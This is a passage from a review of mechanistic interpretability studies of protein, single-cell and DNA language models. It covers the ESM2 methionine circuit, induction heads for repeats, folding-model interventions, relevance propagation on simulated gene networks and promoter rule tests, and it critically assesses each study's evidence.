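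This method traces a circuit through the transcoders, so its accuracy depends on how well they imitate the MLPs. When Hosokawa and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with transcoders, the model's loss rose from 2.48 to 4.63. Removing the MLPs altogether raised it to 12.67, so by this measure the transcoders recover about 79 per cent of what the MLPs contribute. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, though, the original model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens, and the model with transcoders as if among about 100. Any circuit traced this way therefore misses a lot of the computation.

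The text format causes further difficulties. Of 20 randomly chosen features from layer 12, Hosokawa and colleagues could link seven to a specific gene or gene family. Even these respond to fragments of names, such as "SB" in the WSB genes or "X" in YBX1 and YBX3. Others respond to a "2" at the end of any gene name. Such a feature tracks spelling and could carry biological information only in combination with others.

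For the main demonstration, they gave the model the top 128 genes of one endothelial cell, the type that lines blood vessels, and it correctly answered "endothelial cell of artery". They then traced which features contributed to one of the most active features on the last token of the prompt. Many were features for the wording of the question. Among the features for gene names, those for VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1 stood out, and all three genes have well-known roles in endothelial cells.

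In the circuit that Hosokawa and colleagues describe, the model appears to recognise an endothelial cell by familiar endothelial genes, as a biologist would. They say that such circuits "correspond to real-world biological mechanisms", but this one is a sensible way to classify a cell and does not show which gene regulates which. The model's training also included abstracts from the biological literature, so it may have learned the association from text as well as from cells. The circuit is still a hypothesis about the model, because the team did not remove the VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1 features from the original network to see whether the answer changed.

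## Circuits traced in full in protein models

Researchers have run tests on protein models that no one has yet run on the Cell2Sentence circuit. In the best case, which involves a very simple biological rule, they can identify the components that produce a prediction, break the prediction by removing them, restore it by putting them back, and say which inputs the model will get wrong.

### How ESM2-8M starts a protein

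Cells begin nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, because the RNA signal that starts protein synthesis also codes for it. Enzymes often cut the methionine off afterwards. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied how the smallest ESM2 model (8 million parameters, six layers) handles this rule. They hid the first amino acid of a sequence and looked at what the model predicted in its place.

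With the first position left blank, the model predicted methionine for most of 500 sequences that start with another amino acid. It also predicted methionine for 57 of a mixed set of 63 sequences that included shuffled proteins and random strings. The six exceptions were chains of a single repeated amino acid, and methionine ranked second in all six. When Jedryszek and Crook put alanines after the blank, each extra one raised the logit for alanine but hardly changed the logit for methionine. Alanine overtook methionine after nine or ten. The model therefore seems to combine a roughly constant bias towards methionine at the first position with evidence from the rest of the sequence.

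To find the source of this push, they zeroed each of the 12 attention and MLP blocks in turn, but only at the blank. Removing the attention in layer 6 broke the prediction in 91 per cent of sequences, and no other block had a comparable effect. Removing only head 8, one of that layer's 20 heads, broke it in about 65 per cent. The other heads had little effect when removed one at a time, so the gap between 65 and 91 suggests that they can partly replace head 8.

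Head 8 attends almost exclusively to the start token, which ESM2 places before every sequence and users often discard. Blocking only the head's attention to this token did almost as much damage as removing the head. The head's output at the blank has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with the direction that raises methionine's logit, far higher than that of any other head in the layer.

The start token is present in every sequence and head 8 runs at every position, yet the full model never predicted methionine in these tests when the blank was further along the protein. To find out why, Jedryszek and Crook patched activations between two runs of the same protein, one with the blank in first place and one with it further along. Copying the start token's activations from the first run into the second changed nothing. Copying head 8's query at the blank restored methionine in 93 per cent of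 cases, so the information about position is in the query.

### Building the query

The query depends on what earlier layers wrote at the blank and on a rotation. ESM2 encodes position by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotating every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Their dot product then depends on the distance between the two tokens. Head 8 has eight such pairs, and its score for the start token, before the usual scaling, is

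$$q \cdot k = \sum_{f=0}^{7} \lVert q_f\rVert\,\lVert k_f\rVert \cos\theta_f$$

where $\theta_f$ is the angle between query and key in pair $f$ after rotation. The fastest pair turns by one radian per position, so it completes a circle every 6.28 positions.

This pair matters most. With the blank at position 1, its query has a length of 1.14 and a cosine of about 0.80 with the start token's key, which has a length of about 6.7, so the pair adds roughly 1.14 × 6.7 × 0.80 = 6.1 to the score. At position 10, the query's length is 0.15 and the cosine is near zero, so the pair adds almost nothing. Rotation cannot change a vector's length, so the shortening must come from the earlier layers. As a check, Jedryszek and Crook rotated head 8's query by one extra position at a time, and methionine's lead over the highest-scoring alternative rose and fell about every six steps.

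They attribute 39 per cent of the total difference in score to length and 61 per cent to direction. This split depends heavily on which query serves as the reference, with the share for length ranging from 15 to 62 per cent.

Head 8 of layer 1 helps write the query's content. The table shows how the two heads depend on each other and how the content depends on the rotation.

| Test | Condition | Methionine comes top |
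|---|---|---|
| Blank in first place, selected heads only | Layer 1, head 8 | 50% |
| | Layer 6, head 8 | 5% |
| | Both outputs added, bypassing the layers between | 15% |
| | Both heads, connected as usual | 100% |
| Blank further along, query patched | Content from the first position | 34% |
| | Rotation from the first position | 1% |
| | Both | 93% |

Adding the two heads' outputs unexpectedly did worse than the early head alone, so 15 per cent is an imperfect baseline. Still, the jump to 100 per cent when the heads are connected is strong evidence that the early head works by shaping the later head's query. Other heads also contribute. When Jedryszek and Crook gave twelve earlier heads the rotation that belongs to the first position, the model predicted methionine at 79 per cent of later positions.

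### A default that other circuits can outvote

Head 8 has no mechanism that turns it off at later positions. When Jedryszek and Crook removed everything outside the minimal circuit, the circuit predicted methionine at 41 per cent of later positions, while the full model predicted it at none. Without the rotations, the circuit predicted it at all of them. Other circuits in the full model evidently favour other amino acids strongly enough to outweigh head 8's effect.

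Jedryszek and Crook haven't identified those competitors, so even this account covers only one side of the competition. One of their tests of competition is also weaker than it sounds. They transplanted head 8's output from sequences where methionine wins into chains of one repeated amino acid, and methionine still lost. They describe this as artificially strengthening the signal, but if the signal is roughly constant, the transplant barely changes it and doesn't show what a stronger signal would do.

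The minimal circuit also depends on the ablation method. Zeroing components only at the blank leaves two attention heads as the core. Zeroing them at every position, including the start token, most often leaves the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 4 and the attention in layer 6. These MLPs build the vector that head 8 reads from the start token, where the first method left them active. Keeping the MLPs active at both the start token and the blank preserved every prediction, while keeping them active at only one of the two preserved none. The two circuits are compatible, but a description of a behaviour's circuit is incomplete unless it states what the researchers left active.

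In a cell, a ribosome finds the start signal in RNA and begins the protein with methionine. ESM2-8M also puts methionine first, but it does so by retrieving a stored default whenever the masked position is the first one, and no part of the circuit corresponds to the ribosome or the signal. The default may reflect record-keeping as much as biology. UniProt, the database used in these tests, normally lists a protein with its initial methionine even if the cell later removes it, and many of the sequences that start differently are fragments. Learning when cells remove methionine would therefore have done little to improve the model's predictions in training, although the next amino acid largely determines whether they do. Only the circuit reveals that the model's confidence in methionine has almost nothing to do with the particular protein.

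### Copying from a repeat

Many proteins contain the same stretch of amino acids twice, often with a few differences because the copies have mutated since the duplication. If one copy reads HQLSFYGVAFALG and the other HQLSFYG_PFALG, the blank is probably V. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) traced how two larger models, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million), fill such blanks. Both models were right more than 99 per cent of the time for exact repeats, including repeats of random amino acids, and about 79 per cent for natural repeats whose copies differ.

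To find the parts responsible, they replaced every amino acid in the intact copy with its most common evolutionary substitute, then used attribution patching to estimate how much each head and MLP contributes to the difference in the prediction. They kept the highest-ranked parts, gave all the others their activations from the altered sequence, and measured faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{altered}}}{L_{\text{intact}} - L_{\text{altered}}}$$

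$L$ is the average log probability of the correct amino acid. If it is −0.2 in the intact model, −3.2 on the altered sequence and −0.65 with only the circuit running normally, the faithfulness is 2.55/3.0, or 0.85. Pomerants and colleagues used 0.85 as their threshold. Reaching it in ESM-3 took about 14 per cent of the model's parts on exact repeats and 17 per cent on inexact ones. The circuit for inexact repeats includes most of the model's MLPs, so it is less compact than the percentage suggests, but about 3 per cent of the neurons in those MLPs recovered nearly all of the circuit's performance.

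The central parts are induction heads, which researchers first found in language models. When a phrase recurs, these heads attend to what followed it the first time and make the same continuation more likely. In ESM-3, they attend from the blank to the matching position in the other copy and promote the amino acid there. Pomerants and colleagues clustered 149 of the circuit's heads into 99 that attend at fixed distances, 43 that favour particular amino acids and a few induction heads. The fixed-distance heads and early MLPs appear to align the two copies, the induction heads then copy the amino acid, and late MLPs adjust the final probabilities. This sequence is less firmly established than the methionine circuit because the evidence for it comes largely from attribution scores and decoded intermediate vectors.

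Some of the early neurons respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. This biological part of the mechanism resembles the substitution scores in standard alignment software. The finding could be circular because the altered sequences used the same substitution table. Pomerants and colleagues repeated the search with one copy scrambled instead, and recovered 73.5 per cent of the neurons that match groups of similar amino acids.

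The circuit also helps to explain the model's errors. These are ESM-3's accuracies on inexact repeats:

| Share of positions that differ | Length 1–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 77% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 25–50% | 45% | 63% | 85% | 92% | 96% |

When Pomerants and colleagues gradually mutated one copy of an exact repeat, the induction heads' contribution held steady and then fell sharply. It fell when 30 to 40 per cent of positions differed for repeats of length 10, and when about 70 per cent differed for repeats of length 20. Accuracy was also poor (43 per cent for ESM-3) when one copy had gained or lost amino acids, which shifts the alignment. The circuit analysis excludes these cases and most other failures because it used only sequences on which the model did well.

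### Contacts that depend on two amino acids

An earlier paper, *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, reports that ESM-2 recovers protein contacts best when it receives local windows of sequence, which suggests that it stores patterns for pairs of interacting fragments. As researchers unmask more of the protein around two distant segments, the predicted contacts between them can stay near random and then suddenly appear. The inputs just before and after this jump are nearly identical but produce very different outputs, which makes them well suited to patching.

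In an August 2025 preprint, *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues studied how the contact score in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 jumps when a few more amino acids are revealed. In the bacterial enzyme MetXA, revealing two more raised the score from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86. The team encoded the activations at eight layers with sparse autoencoders, then set each feature at each position to its value from the low-scoring input and measured how far the contact score fell.

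Keeping 2,401 feature-position pairs at their high-scoring values was enough to retain 70 per cent of MetXA's score, and 1,801 pairs were enough for TOP2. Nainani and colleagues report these as 0.022 and 0.015 per cent of all pairs. The percentages are so small partly because sparse autoencoders leave nearly every feature at zero. If 64 of the 4,096 features were active at each position, as in the ESMC dictionary, the MetXA circuit would be about 1.4 per cent of the active pairs.

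Nainani and colleagues describe a two-step mechanism in which features in layer 4 detect short motifs and then activate features in layers 8 to 16 that recognise whole protein domains. For example, one layer-4 feature activates two positions before an isoleucine. In MetXA, it activates at position 131 only once the isoleucine at 133 is visible. The term "motif" is used loosely here, since many of these features detect one amino acid at a fixed distance.

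The researchers used path patching to test whether motif features drive later domain features. They set a motif feature to its low-scoring value, recorded how a domain feature changed, and inserted only that changed domain value into a fresh run. Several motif features affected the contact score through the domain feature for MetXA's own family, which is good causal evidence for the link. But only 28 of the 316 strongest links in MetXA joined two features that the researchers had labeled.

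The account has other large gaps. In layer 8, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct produced a score of 0.255 by itself, against a target of 0.40. Labelled domain features accounted for 47 per cent of the rest, and most of that came from features named after domains that MetXA doesn't have. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds, but it is at least as likely that the labels are too narrow. Of the 23 domain labels they tested on other proteins, 17 or 18 (the text and the abstract differ) separated proteins with the domain from those without it at an AUROC of about 0.95 or more. They say that their links are causal within the model and do not address biochemical causality.

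### Two stages in folding models

ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. It runs ESM-2 on the sequence and passes the result through a trunk of 48 blocks, which maintains one vector for each amino acid and another for each pair. A final module computes the coordinates from both sets of vectors. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) intervened on this trunk and on the trunks of two other predictors, OpenFold and Boltz-1.

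The researchers worked mainly with two shapes, the helix and the hairpin, in which the chain doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. In about 10,000 trials, they copied activations from a hairpin in one protein into a helical region of another, or the reverse. Copying the vectors for both single amino acids and pairs of amino acids in every block produced the donor's shape in about 40 per cent of trials. They then repeated the successful trials one block at a time. In ESMFold and OpenFold, the vectors for single amino acids had an effect only in early blocks, and the vectors for pairs had an effect later. In Boltz-1, the pair vectors had an effect from block 3 to block 47, not just in late blocks.

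Information has to pass from the first kind of vector to the second, and Lu and colleagues showed when this happens by cutting the route at different blocks. When they cut it in the early blocks, copying a hairpin's amino-acid vectors into the first block almost never produced a hairpin. Cuts that began after block 12 had no effect.

Electric charge is part of what passes through. Opposite charges on facing strands help to hold some real hairpins together. Lu and colleagues took the average vector for positively charged amino acids, subtracted the average for negatively charged ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $v$. They then changed two neighbouring helices without touching the sequence:

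$$s_i' = s_i + \alpha v \ \text{ (first helix)}, \qquad s_i' = s_i - \alpha v \ \text{ (second helix)}$$

In early blocks, this turned some of the helices into hairpins in all three models. Giving both strands of existing hairpins the same charge pushed them apart by about 10 ångströms. Random directions of matched size had weaker effects, a kind of control that the Geneformer steering experiments lacked. Because the result also depends on sign, general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

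In later blocks, a linear probe could predict the distance between two amino acids from their pair vector with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. When Lu and colleagues moved the vectors along the probe's direction, hairpins formed, so the models use this information, although the intervention was large, at 20 standard deviations. The cell models that Zhang, Yang and Li studied did not use the probe directions they tested.

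Pair vectors from one model also work in another to some extent. After a linear conversion, patches from OpenFold produced hairpins in ESMFold at a peak rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for ESMFold's own patches. The two models were trained on many of the same experimental structures, which may be why they organise pair vectors similarly.

The two stages describe the order in which the model computes. They do not show that a real protein settles its charges before its distances, because the trunk was trained to predict finished structures, not to follow a chain as it folds. The charge experiments also do not show whether the model represents physical attraction or has only learned that facing strands tend to carry opposite charges. Lu and colleagues suggest comparing such interventions with proteins whose shape measurably changes with acidity, which would test the results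 against biology.

A later study, *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), trained sparse dictionaries on ESMFold's trunk and classed 91 per cent of the pair representation as geometric. It also connected the features into a circuit and reported that known biochemistry supports about 73 per cent of the links. That result is more impressive if biochemistry would rarely support a link between two features chosen at random.

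### Transcoders that span layers

Each of these studies started from one behaviour. Transcoders offer a more general route, because a single trained replacement for a model's MLPs can serve for many behaviours. The difficulty, as in Cell2Sentence, is that errors build up when a separate transcoder replaces each layer. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, let the features of every layer contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones:

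$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} + b^{\ell}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the active features of layer $\ell'$, at most 16 per position, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the estimated output of layer $\ell$. ESM2-8M has six layers, so the replacement needs 21 decoder matrices instead of six. It has about 28 million parameters, three and a half times as many as ESM2-8M.

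Tsui and colleagues used ESM2's final MLP output to train classifiers that recognise protein families and small networks that predict how mutations affect a protein's function. They then gave both the transcoders' approximation of that output.

| | Protein family (F1) | Effect of mutations (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ESM2-8M | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, all features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
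| Cross-layer transcoder, circuit only | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Separate transcoders, all features | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Separate transcoders, circuit only | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The gain over separate transcoders is large for families and small for mutations. The circuits average about 150 features for families and 167 for mutations, less than 1 per cent of the dictionary, and keep 79 and 74 per cent of the original performance. These percentages partly reflect the procedure, which adds features until a circuit reaches 70 per cent of the original score or matches the full transcoder, so the small number of features needed is more informative.

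In the circuit for protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, a layer-1 feature for the amino acid arginine feeds a layer-3 feature for HRD, a three-letter motif in the enzyme's active site. Layer 5 has features for the site that binds the fuel molecule ATP and for a nearby loop. This is a plausible route from individual amino acids to functional sites. An example from the bacterial protein GB1 is less convincing. A mutation that replaces a crucial tryptophan turns off two features in the circuit, which Tsui and colleagues interpret as the loss of a binding site. But both features detect tryptophan, so they would turn off regardless of that tryptophan's function.

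Steering with these circuits produced variants with higher predicted fitness than the alternatives in most comparisons. The fitness predictions came from a neural network with the same design as the ones used to find the circuits, and the proteins were not made in the lab.

The method's main limitation is its treatment of attention. In the family and mutation tests, Tsui and colleagues kept the outputs of ESM2's attention heads at their original values, because recomputing them from the transcoder's approximations made performance much worse. In the methionine circuit, which is in the same model, the decisive step is an attention head attending to the start token. A transcoder circuit with fixed attention outputs would include the result of that step without explaining it. Cross-layer links can also hide steps, because an early feature can write directly to the last layer and reproduce in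 one step what the model does in two. The group has since extended the method to ProGen3, a model that generates new proteins (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*).

### Why proteins came first

Nobody has tested why circuit tracing succeeded in protein models sooner than in single-cell models, but the experiments suggest that sequence order was the biggest advantage because it allows small, meaningful edits. Researchers can move a blank from the first position to the eleventh, alter one copy of a repeat, or reveal two more amino acids while everything else stays in place. In Geneformer, by contrast, changing one gene's expression can shift the rank of many others.

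It also helped that the tasks had clear right answers. Most blanks in a natural protein could hold several amino acids, but the researchers chose cases where the rest of the input almost completely determines the right one. There are only 20 standard amino acids to choose from, compared with more than 20,000 genes for Geneformer. The folding models output a structure, and standard software can determine whether it contains a hairpin.

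Researchers have traced circuits in larger protein models as well as small ones, but less completely. The methionine study could test every head and block because ESM2-8M is tiny, and whether larger models start proteins the same way is still unknown. ESM-3, ESM-C and the ESM-2 in the contact study all have more parameters than the largest Geneformer. In these models, researchers have found important parts and a likely order of events, but only for copying a repeat or folding a hairpin. No one has traced a circuit this well for a prediction that doctors or protein engineers depend on, such as whether a mutation causes disease.

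Geneformer may have a version of the methionine problem. Some genes occupy certain ranks far more often than others, and the model presumably combines this default with evidence from the other genes in the cell. A researcher could mask a gene, vary the other genes while holding its rank fixed, and look for the heads that carry each signal. This would give single-cell research a behaviour simple enough to trace from input to output, though it would not reveal any gene regulation.

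## Tests where the right answer is known

The methionine study got as far as it did partly because researchers already knew the rule that ESM2 should have learned. Few rules of gene regulation are that certain, so some researchers build the answer into the experiment. They simulate cells from a network they wrote, or they edit sequences so that one known rule separates a working version from a broken one. These experiments can test whether a model learned the rule, and whether an interpretability method would find the rule in a model that had learned it. The second test is a positive control, which Kendiukhov's attention study at first lacked.

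### Passing relevance backward

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes one output of a model and divides it among the inputs. It works backward, layer by layer. Each neuron receives some relevance from the layer above and hands it down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

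Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$. If a neuron has two inputs with activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and −2, their contributions are 6 and −2, which add up to 4. If a relevance of 4 arrives at the neuron, the inputs receive 6 and −2. Because the total stays the same, the scores of the input genes add up, at least approximately, to the output being explained. Unlike an attention map, the scores are specific to the chosen output and cover the whole network.

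The formula leaves open how to assign relevance at an attention head, which multiplies attention weights by value vectors that also depend on the input. One version of LRP treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. Another, AttnLRP, also sends some back through the softmax. To choose between them, the team masked genes from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output. In scGPT the gap was 5.14 for AttnLRP, 0.89 for attention rollout, which combines attention maps across layers, and −1.58 for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the smallest Cell2Sentence model they tested, attention rollout did about as badly as random scores. Choosing LRP's rules with the same test gives LRP an advantage, but that could hardly account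 for a difference this large.

Zhang and colleagues show more clearly that an attribution method can mislead. They trained control models with gene identities randomised on every pass, so the identities could not help with any prediction. Integrated gradients still assigned the identities 75 to 95 per cent of the credit. The method multiplies each gradient by the distance between an input vector and its baseline, and a vector can be far from its baseline without carrying any information. They did not test LRP in the same way.

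### Marker genes in real cells

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues first tested LRP on a task with a partly known answer. They froze several versions of scGPT and Cell2Sentence, trained linear probes to predict cell types from the final-layer vectors, and used LRP to trace each prediction back to the genes. The data covered about 61,000 blood cells and as many brain nuclei. LRP ranked known marker genes for the predicted type near the top far more often than ranking genes by expression did. Among the 22 blood subtypes, markers also ranked higher in cells that the probe classified correctly than in those it misclassified.

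These markers are weak ground truth, because the team took candidates from public databases and then assessed them by how well their expression separated the classes in the same benchmark. An accurate classifier has to rely on genes that separate the classes, so the result mainly rules out shortcuts such as sequencing depth. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a linear classifier trained directly on the counts, which might recover the markers just as well.

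In Cell2Sentence, relevance was heavily concentrated in the earliest positions of the sentence, most of all in the version built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2. The most active genes are listed first, so the model may rely on them because they are informative or just because of their position. Shuffling the genes would help to separate these explanations, although no model was trained on shuffled cells.

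The team also looked at markers that two related subtypes share, such as CCL5 and GZMA, which mark both CD4 and CD8 effector memory T cells. These two markers' contribution to telling the subtypes apart was close to zero when the count included only relevance that stayed within the pair, and much larger when it included their interactions with other genes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the markers become informative mainly through context. That may be right, but the Cell2Sentence model had up to a thousand genes in its input, so nearly every path through the network would include some other gene, whatever the model had learned.

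### A simulated cell with 128 genes

For perturbations, the team wrote its own gene regulatory network. Each of 128 genes has ten regulators, chosen at random, and each link has a random sign and strength. The expression levels $x$ change over time according to

$$dx = (Ax + b + \gamma)\,dt + \sigma\,dw$$

The matrix $A$ represents the network, $b$ sets the baseline, $\gamma$ is a perturbation of one gene, and the last term is random noise. Once the system settles, the perturbation has changed average expression by $-A^{-1}\gamma$, which includes indirect effects. The off-diagonal part of $A\gamma$ gives only the direct effects.

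In a system of three genes that each decay at a rate of 1, gene 1 raises gene 2 with strength 2, and gene 2 raises gene 3 with strength 0.5. A push of 1 on gene 1 eventually raises the three genes by 1, 2 and 1. Gene 3 responds as much as gene 1 does, even though gene 1 directly affects only gene 2.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million unperturbed cells from this simulator. They then joined it to STATE, which predicts perturbed cells from a set of control cells and a code for the perturbed gene. After training on about a million perturbed cells, the combined model was good at telling perturbations apart. In 96 per cent of comparisons, its prediction was closer to the right perturbation's average than to another's. It was worse at predicting exact expression values, with an error of 0.855 over all genes, compared with 0.606 from predicting the average perturbed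 cell every time.

The team then scored every gene's response to every perturbation in several ways and compared the scores with the true network. They built a null by rewiring the network 999 times while preserving each gene's numbers of incoming and outgoing links.

- Subtracting average control expression from average perturbed expression in the simulated data, with no model involved, was much the best guide to the network.
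- The same subtraction applied to the model's predictions did clearly worse, and the relevance of the perturbation code did about as well as those predictions.
- The relevance of the perturbed gene's own expression in control cells identified direct links modestly better than chance ($p = 0.001$, the lowest value that 999 rewirings allow). It did not recover whether a link was activating or repressing, or the total effects.
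- Masking the gene and watching the prediction change was close to the null.

The relevance of the perturbation code is limited evidence that STATE learned the network. Each perturbation has its own code, and cells from all 128 perturbations appeared in training, so STATE could learn the response to each code separately without representing any links between genes. The third score is closest to what researchers hope to get out of Geneformer, because it measures how the model relates one gene's expression to another's. This score was weak even with a known network and millions of cells.

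The training data may be part of the reason. In a linear system of this kind, unperturbed cells provide information about the network only through their averages and covariances. The covariances of 128 genes contain 8,256 distinct numbers, while $A$ has 16,384 entries, so many different networks would fit the same cells unless there are other constraints.

In-silico deletion did better on the data that Zhang and colleagues simulated, where it beat gene frequency at finding the 40 planted transcription factors among 600 genes (AUROC 0.684 versus 0.520). This is a modest success, but it does not show which genes each factor regulates.

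### How the choice of null changed the answer

Biologists seldom know a whole network, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the comparison as if they knew only a small part of it. For each perturbation, they took the six genes that changed most and used only the knowledge of which ones were direct targets. A method scored well if it ranked those targets among its top 20 genes.

By this measure, every score derived from the model beat a control with randomly chosen targets and another in which the team swapped the perturbations around, but none significantly beat the rewired networks.

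Suppose, for example, that a perturbation strongly changes six genes, two of which are direct targets, and a method ranks all six in its top 20. The method has found both targets, whereas a randomly chosen gene would have had only about a 16 per cent chance of being in the top 20. But the method would have scored just as well if any other two of the six had been the targets, so it detects genes that change without distinguishing direct targets from indirect ones. Published comparisons between single-cell models and knockdown data could contain the same error whenever their only control is a random set of genes.

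The successes are misleading, but the failure to beat the rewired networks is also weak evidence. The test has little power because each perturbation has so few known targets, and the relevance of gene expression did beat the rewired networks when the team used every link.

As a further control, the team used five copies of the model with entirely random weights and five with a pretrained scGPT but an untrained STATE. After five rounds of training on perturbations, the trained model's relevance scores already matched the known targets better than the control models' scores did, but its predicted expression changes did not match them any better than the controls' predictions. Relevance may therefore reveal learning earlier than the output does. The team kept scGPT frozen during those five rounds, so anything the model had learned about perturbations by then was in STATE.

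How far these results apply to real cells depends on how closely the simulator resembles them. In the 128-gene network, every gene can regulate others, effects add up linearly, and a regulator's activity is its expression level. In real cells, few genes encode transcription factors, responses saturate, and a factor's activity can change while its RNA stays constant. *MapPFN* (2026), which trains a model to predict perturbation effects, uses a more detailed simulator called SERGIO that also imitates the noise of a common sequencing method. If a method fails on the simple network, there is little reason to expect it to work on real data, but success on that network would not be enough to show that it does.

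### Promoters with their parts in the wrong place

Biologists worked out the rules of bacterial promoters long before anyone trained a DNA model. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where an enzyme attaches to copy a gene into RNA. In the most common type in *E. coli*, the enzyme recognises two short motifs, TTGACA (the −35 box) and TATAAT (the −10 box), about 17 letters apart. A mutation in the −10 box weakens the promoter, but two other elements can compensate: an AT-rich stretch called the UP element and the letters TGT just before the −10 box. The UP element works only upstream of the −35 box.

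Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, turned this rule into 650 sequences of 100 letters each. The most important sequences come in three versions. The first has a damaged −10 box, the second adds both compensating elements, and the third has the same letters as the second but places the UP element on the wrong side of the −35 box. Cheng and Zhang compared the likelihoods that each model assigns to the whole sequences. A model that has learned the rule should assign the second version a higher likelihood than either of the others.

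| Model | Prefers compensated to damaged | Prefers compensated to misplaced | Correlation of likelihood with AT content |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 63% | 48% | 0.78 |
| Evo2-1B | 60% | 46% | 0.96 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 54% | 40% | not reported |
| GROVER | 52% | 52% | not reported |
| Caduceus | 49% | 42% | 0.87 |
| Biophysical model | 100% | 98% | – |
| Biophysical model, relative positions only | 100% | 92% | – |
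| Biophysical model, no position rule | 63% | 56% | – |

None of the five DNA models reliably detected the misplaced element. Only HyenaDNA ranked compensated promoters above damaged ones significantly more often than chance after correction for multiple testing, and its ranking seems to have reflected AT content. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the UP element with random letters of the same AT content, HyenaDNA's score was almost unchanged, at 62 per cent. Raising the background's AT content also raised the likelihood in all three models they tested for this effect.

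The biophysical model has about 100 parameters. It adds up scores for the motifs, gives a bonus for each compensating element in the right place, and penalises the wrong spacing. An obvious objection is that Cheng and Zhang built the rule into the model. Their second version, which only requires the elements to be in the right order and roughly the right distance apart, did nearly as well, but those requirements are themselves the rule. The comparison shows that a model with very little capacity can solve the test, but not that a small model would learn the rule from genomes.

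Several of the more striking claims have weaker support. Cheng and Zhang report that Evo2-1B and Caduceus score a misplaced UP element higher than a correctly placed one, by 0.55 and 0.75 units of log-likelihood. Each condition had 30 sequences, and the standard deviation they report for HyenaDNA was about 4. If the sequences were independent and the other models' scores vary as much, the standard error of each difference is about 1, so neither difference is good evidence that the model consistently scores the wrong position higher. The claim that composition matters 46 times as much as position has the same weakness, because it divides HyenaDNA's response to AT content, 21 units, by a difference of 0.46 that could easily be zero.

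They also argue that scale makes the bias worse, because likelihood correlates most strongly with AT content in the largest model, Evo2-1B. But the effect was smallest in that model. Over the same range of AT content, its likelihood rose by 16 units, compared with 21 for HyenaDNA and 24 for Caduceus.

Training data could explain some of the DNA models' failures. HyenaDNA and the tested version of Nucleotide Transformer were trained on the human genome. Cheng and Zhang describe GROVER as a bacterial model, but the paper they cite for it is about the human genome. Human cells do not use this kind of promoter, so these models had little opportunity to learn the rule. Evo2-1B is a much fairer test because its training data include bacteria, and it also failed to detect the misplaced element.

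Another reply is that the likelihood of a whole sequence is a crude measure, because most of the 100 letters are random background, which can mask a small preference about one element. *C3P* (2026), a paper on bacterial promoters, cites evidence that a DNA model can contain more information than such a score reveals. Researchers applied the Categorical Jacobian, the method that recovers contacts from protein models, to a model called gLM2 and found that it had learned the boundaries of the two boxes in an *E. coli* promoter. However, a model could locate the boxes without having learned which arrangements of them work.

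Defenders' best evidence comes from the larger Evo 2. In *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences*, Jiang, Liu and Wang (2025) took artificial genes that work in bacteria, yeast or human cells and moved one essential part, such as the promoter or the stop signal, to a place where the gene could not produce its protein. A model passed on a type of rearrangement if it gave the broken versions significantly lower likelihoods. Nine of the 12 models failed at least half of the rearrangements in at least one of five datasets, but Evo2-7B and the much smaller GENERanno did well throughout. Some DNA models are therefore sensitive to the order of a gene's parts. But the standard is lenient, because with 1,500 genes per dataset even a slight average drop can be statistically significant. Success also fell sharply for genes to which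 a model gave low likelihoods even when intact, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the models are matching familiar sequences.

### Renaming the amino acids

Protein models are usually thought to predict contacts well because they have learned coevolution, which older methods calculate directly. Those methods fit a Potts model to an alignment, a table with one related protein per row and corresponding positions in the same column. The Potts model assigns a coupling to every pair of amino acids at every pair of positions, and large couplings suggest that the two positions are in contact.

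Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether protein models do the same calculation. They renamed the amino acids throughout a protein family, so that every lysine (K) might become a tryptophan (W) and every glutamate (E) a glycine (G). If K in column 5 usually went with E in column 40, W now goes with G exactly as often. Renaming doesn't change how much each column varies, how strongly the columns depend on each other, or how many differences there are between any two proteins.

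A Potts model has to return the same contacts. Renaming only reorders the rows and columns of each block of couplings, so with $P$ as the matrix that does the reordering,

$$J_{ij}' = P^{\top} J_{ij} P, \qquad \lVert J_{ij}' \rVert = \lVert J_{ij} \rVert$$

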